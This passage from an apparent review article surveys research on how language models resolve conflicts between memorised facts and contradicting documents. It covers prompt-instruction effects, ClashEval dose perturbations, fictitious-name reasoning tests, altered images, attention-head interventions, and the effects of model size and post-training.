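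Both figures appear in an attempt to reconcile the two studies by Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. The proposal is that researchers had been comparing three different situations, or "regimes", each with its own main influence:

- When a model sees only a document, the quality of the document matters most. Swapping one name leaves clues behind. For example, a passage that makes London the capital of Poland might still mention the Vistula.
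- When the model has already given its own answer, what matters most is how often it met the fact in training.
- When the prompt tells the model which source to use, that instruction matters most.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, the set of questions about little-known entities, and grouped the questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each document was one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence. The last column comes from a separate test of 100 questions.

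| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subject | Sentence alone, famous subject | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
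| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The instruction in the prompt had the largest effect. All five models always followed the sentence when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the three commercial models mostly ignored the sentence, but DeepSeek V3 followed it 71% of the time.

### Are there really three regimes?

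The table is weaker evidence for three separate processes than it looks, because percentages near 100% hide changes in the odds. With the sentence alone, DeepSeek's odds of following it were 2.3 times higher for obscure subjects than for famous ones, and 2.4 times higher after the model had given its own answer. For Llama the ratios were about 7 and 5. So in these two models, popularity mattered about as much with the sentence alone, where the framework gives it a minor role, as it did after the model had answered. The simplest explanation is that answering first made the sentence less persuasive for famous and obscure subjects alike, which lowered the percentages to a range where the effect of popularity shows. GPT-5.5 fits the framework better, since its ratio rose from 2 to 7, but the 2 rests on only three answers that didn't follow the sentence.

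Other studies also find that prior knowledge matters when a model sees only one document. Yu and colleagues found that the more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often models gave its real capital. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the test on 31 open models in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) and found a clear effect in 17.

The two conversations also differed in wording. When the model had already answered, the prompt introduced the false sentence with "New source disagrees", which may have made the model less likely to accept it. On their own, the models got only 40 to 62% of the answers right, so on many obscure subjects the answer they gave up was only a guess.

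Jeripity Venkata acknowledges not having tested whether the quality of the document explains the original contradiction. Fouilhé and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. All 31 models followed the false claim more often when given the passage, by a median of 19 percentage points. Length alone doesn't explain the increase, because padding the prompt with a paragraph about plant cells had a similar effect in the Pythia family of open models but often had the opposite effect in other families. The comparison leaves out the kind of passage that Longpre and colleagues used, a whole paragraph with one name swapped, so none of these researchers has measured how much the leftover clues matter.

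The two early studies differ by only about 43 points, since models that ignored the document 47% of the time can have followed it at most 53% of the time. Wording alone could account for a difference of this size. When Fouilhé and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, it never gave the memorised capital in a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

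The three situations are useful for sorting experiments, but the odds arithmetic from the first section explains most of the same results with one process. Frequent facts have higher prior odds, and coherent documents have larger likelihood ratios. The arithmetic also explains what happens when one document supports the model's memory and another contradicts it. If both are equally convincing, they cancel out, and the answer depends on the prior. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL such pairs, and its answer matched its memory 97.6% of the time.

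### Distance and confidence

A reader who remembers that a town has 20,000 inhabitants might accept a page that gives 24,000, but not one that gives 2 million. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested whether models behave this way. They paired 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places with documents that contain the answers, then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and changed names slightly (Bob Green to Rob Greene) or absurdly (Bob Green to Blob Lawnface).

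All six models, which date from 2024 or earlier, accepted fewer values as the distance grew. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation in psychiatric patients. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when given no document.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
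| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model used the document to correct its mistake and rejected the most extreme value, but it also accepted a dose 50% higher than the real maximum. Rejecting values that are far from what the model remembers catches errors that a human reader would probably notice anyway, but it misses smaller errors, which can still be harmful in drug doses.

The model also followed the document less often when it was more confident in the answer it gave without one. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the average probability of the tokens in that answer. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the topic. Bayes' rule predicts such a decline, though the declines here are small.

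The next table covers the cases where either memory or the document was correct, but not both.

| Model | Followed a wrong document | Followed a correct document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

(The paper also reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o. This is half of the 61%, and the same halving holds for the other models, so the two figures probably count the same errors but divide them by different totals.)

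Claude Opus accepted correct documents as often as GPT-4o did but wrong ones only half as often, so a model can reject more wrong documents without also rejecting more correct ones. The models accepted wrong documents partly because the standard prompt told them to use the retrieved text to answer the question. When Wu and colleagues changed the prompt to let GPT-4 use its own judgement as well, it followed the documents less, especially where it was confident.

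Retrieval was still useful, because a correct document raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47% to 94%, and false documents are much more common in this test than in ordinary use. Adding four more documents on similar topics made GPT-4o follow wrong documents less often (38% of the time, down from 58% in that comparison) and correct ones only slightly less often. The extra documents hurt Claude Opus more than they helped, because it followed correct documents 78% of the time instead of 90%.

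Wu and colleagues also tested a simple way to choose between the document and the model's memory. The model answers once with the document and once without, and the system keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Models generally assigned higher probabilities to their answers when they had a document to copy from, so the researchers then compared each answer's rank among answers produced the same way, with or without a document. This raised accuracy to 75.4%, but GPT-4o wrongly kept its answer from memory in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%. Like contrastive decoding, the method needs access to the model's probabilities.

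### Facts that change

Documents are most useful for facts that change, such as who holds a public office, but these seem to be the facts on which documents change models' answers least. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a published keynote lecture, summarises results from Augenstein's group on DynamicQA, a dataset of facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Documents changed models' answers most easily on static facts, and a fact's changeability predicted resistance to a document more strongly and more consistently than the fact's popularity did.

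Augenstein calls this counter-intuitive, and it is hard to explain with a simple Bayesian account, in which a model trained on several different answers to a question should assign less probability to any one of them and shift more easily when given a document. The result may partly be due to the measure, which is how far a document shifts the model's whole distribution over answers. If training has already spread the probability over several answers, including the document's, the shift will be smaller.

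Jeripity Venkata found the reverse ranking on PopQA, where popularity predicted resistance but the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not. Both results can be right, because PopQA consists mainly of facts that don't change, such as who directed a film, and the edit count covered the whole entry rather than the particular fact in question. Testing both predictors on facts that do change, with a count of how often each one changed, would show which predicts resistance better.

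Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate the problem. When her group collected real documents for checking claims, few contradicted the models' memory, and models rejected the documents less often than in experiments with invented conflicts.

### The same document with invented names

A model's memory might influence how well it reads a document even when that memory doesn't supply a rival answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoReason*. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They also made ten fictitious versions of every document, with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if a text reports 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Each question therefore requires the same reasoning in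 the real and fictitious versions, and only the familiarity of the material differs.

| Model | Accuracy, real names | Accuracy, invented names | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 |

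Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 78% more errors when the names were invented. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the names, all nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest drop for any one kind of question was 15.7 points.

When models answered reasoning questions about fictitious documents, only 1.0 to 3.2% of their errors matched the original answer about the real subject. This is good evidence that most errors on these documents don't come from skipping the reasoning and recalling that answer. The evidence is weaker for documents that keep the famous name and change one fact, because a text about an invented space programme contains little that would prompt a model to recall Apollo. Some errors may also occur because invented names are harder to keep apart. Most models did significantly worse on the fictitious documents even when a question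 only required them to find a detail in the text.

In a variant of the experiment that comes closer to a true conflict, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as more were replaced, until about half were new, and then partly recovered. Documents that mixed real and invented details were therefore harder than fully invented ones, presumably because the remaining real names still triggered memories that no longer matched the document.

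Thinking raised accuracy but did not close the gap between real and invented names. OLMo 3 7B Think scored about 15 points higher than the version without thinking on real names and 13 points higher on invented ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort, which is not a significant difference.

### Altered pictures

A model may have good reason to reject a document that contradicts its memory, because the document can be wrong about the world. That reason doesn't apply to a question about what a picture shows. If someone adds a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and asks how many stripes the logo in the image has, the correct answer is four, even though the real logo has three.

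*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) put questions of this kind to models that take both images and text. When shown altered versions of familiar subjects, the models counted correctly only 17.05% of the time on average.

That figure alone could mean that the models count badly or that the pictures are hard to read. *CounterCount* tests both explanations by including ordinary pictures and human participants. The models it tested scored 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the alterations were easy to see.

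The 91.6% doesn't prove that the models could count, however. A model can answer "four" for every ordinary picture of a dog and be right without counting its legs. The drop therefore mixes two failures. Sometimes the model detects the extra leg but still gives the usual number, and sometimes it answers without using that part of the picture. Asking the same models to count unfamiliar objects of equal difficulty would help separate the two failures.

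### Heads for memory and heads for context

Several groups have looked inside models for the place where the two answers compete. They focused on *attention heads*, small units that each read from earlier words in the prompt and add something to the model's internal state. Because these additions sum, researchers can estimate how much each head contributes to one answer over the other:

Δ(head) = score added to "London" − score added to "Warsaw"

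A head with a large positive value promotes the answer in the context, and one with a large negative value promotes the memorised answer.

Yu and colleagues found a strong memory head in Pythia-1.4B and multiplied its output by −0.7, which reverses its effect. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, while memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head instead raised memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. The same settings failed on a dataset with questions from other fields. The head mostly promoted geographical words, so it was probably a store of place names rather than a general switch between memory and context.

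Jin and colleagues switched heads off completely in eight models, including GPT-2 XL. On average, removing context heads raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the use of the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. They concluded that conflicts arise in the later layers, where the two groups of heads deliver inconsistent information.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small a sentence that redefined a fact, such as one in which Google developed the iPhone, and then had it complete the same sentence. The model gave the true answer only 4.13% of the time. Switching off two of its 144 attention heads reduced this to 0.65%. When the researchers multiplied these two heads' attention to the word "Google" by five, true answers rose to 50%. The heads favoured the memorised answer by detecting "Google" in the prompt and lowering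 its score, rather than by recalling "Apple".

The two heads suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true. To test whether they detect falsehoods, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, put the true statement in the prompt. Strengthening the heads then made GPT-2 less accurate, with correct answers falling below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times.

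Campregher and colleagues also found that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contained the true answer in the subject. For example, a question about who makes the Apple A5 chip includes the word "Apple". At ten times the normal attention, the model gave the true answer 71% of the time on these prompts but 23% on the rest. Much of the apparent recall from memory was therefore copying from another part of the prompt. The difference was much smaller in the larger Pythia-6.9B.

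In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether heads keep their roles when the document changes. They took the four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the conflict was a single sentence. When the conflict was a coherent passage, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead, one by 0.17 and the other by 0.13. Combining interventions was also unreliable. With coherent passages, changing the three most helpful components raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but changing ten raised it only to 0.14.

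Li and colleagues suggest that altering an early head changes the input to later heads, which shifts their roles. Their method, JuICE, tries to avoid this by running the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few heads that behave consistently across kinds of conflict, and the second run adds scaled copies of those outputs. In most tests, JuICE steered models towards either the document or their memory better than earlier methods did. But the user still has to decide which source to favour, and none of these interventions can detect whether the document is right.

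### Model size and post-training

Larger models rely more on memory in most of these tests. Yu and colleagues found this in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The preference for memory appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries and spread to rarer ones as the models grew. Across the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between size and the share of memorised answers was 0.53.

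Some of that correlation exists only because larger models know more. The smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no memorized answer to give. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.81 for the four kinds of fact that small models often didn't know. They were lower for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43), which every model above about 1.4 billion parameters knew well.

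But ignorance can't explain everything. Larger models did hold on to memorized capitals more firmly within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen3 base families, where the correlation was between 0.82 and 1.00. The exception was the post-trained Qwen3 family, at 0.14.

Augenstein reports what seems to be the opposite result, that larger models make better use of documents on average. Her group counted how often models used a document successfully, which also requires understanding the text and disregarding irrelevant parts. A larger model could be better at both and still be more likely to repeat a capital it learned in training when the document gives a different one.

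Post-training had no consistent direction. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions of the same size:

| Post-trained version | Change in memorised answers, all facts | Change, capitals only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −12.7 points | −10.0 points |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | +20.9 points | +41.4 points |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | −5.0 points | −13.8 points |

Two post-trained versions of the same Ministral base model moved in opposite directions, so the kind of post-training matters more than whether a model had any. The researchers gave every model the same plain text, without the chat format that post-trained models expect, and allowed only ten tokens for the answer. This setup makes the comparison with base models fair, but it prevents the reasoning models from thinking before they answer and may not reflect how any of the post-trained models treat documents in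 ordinary use.
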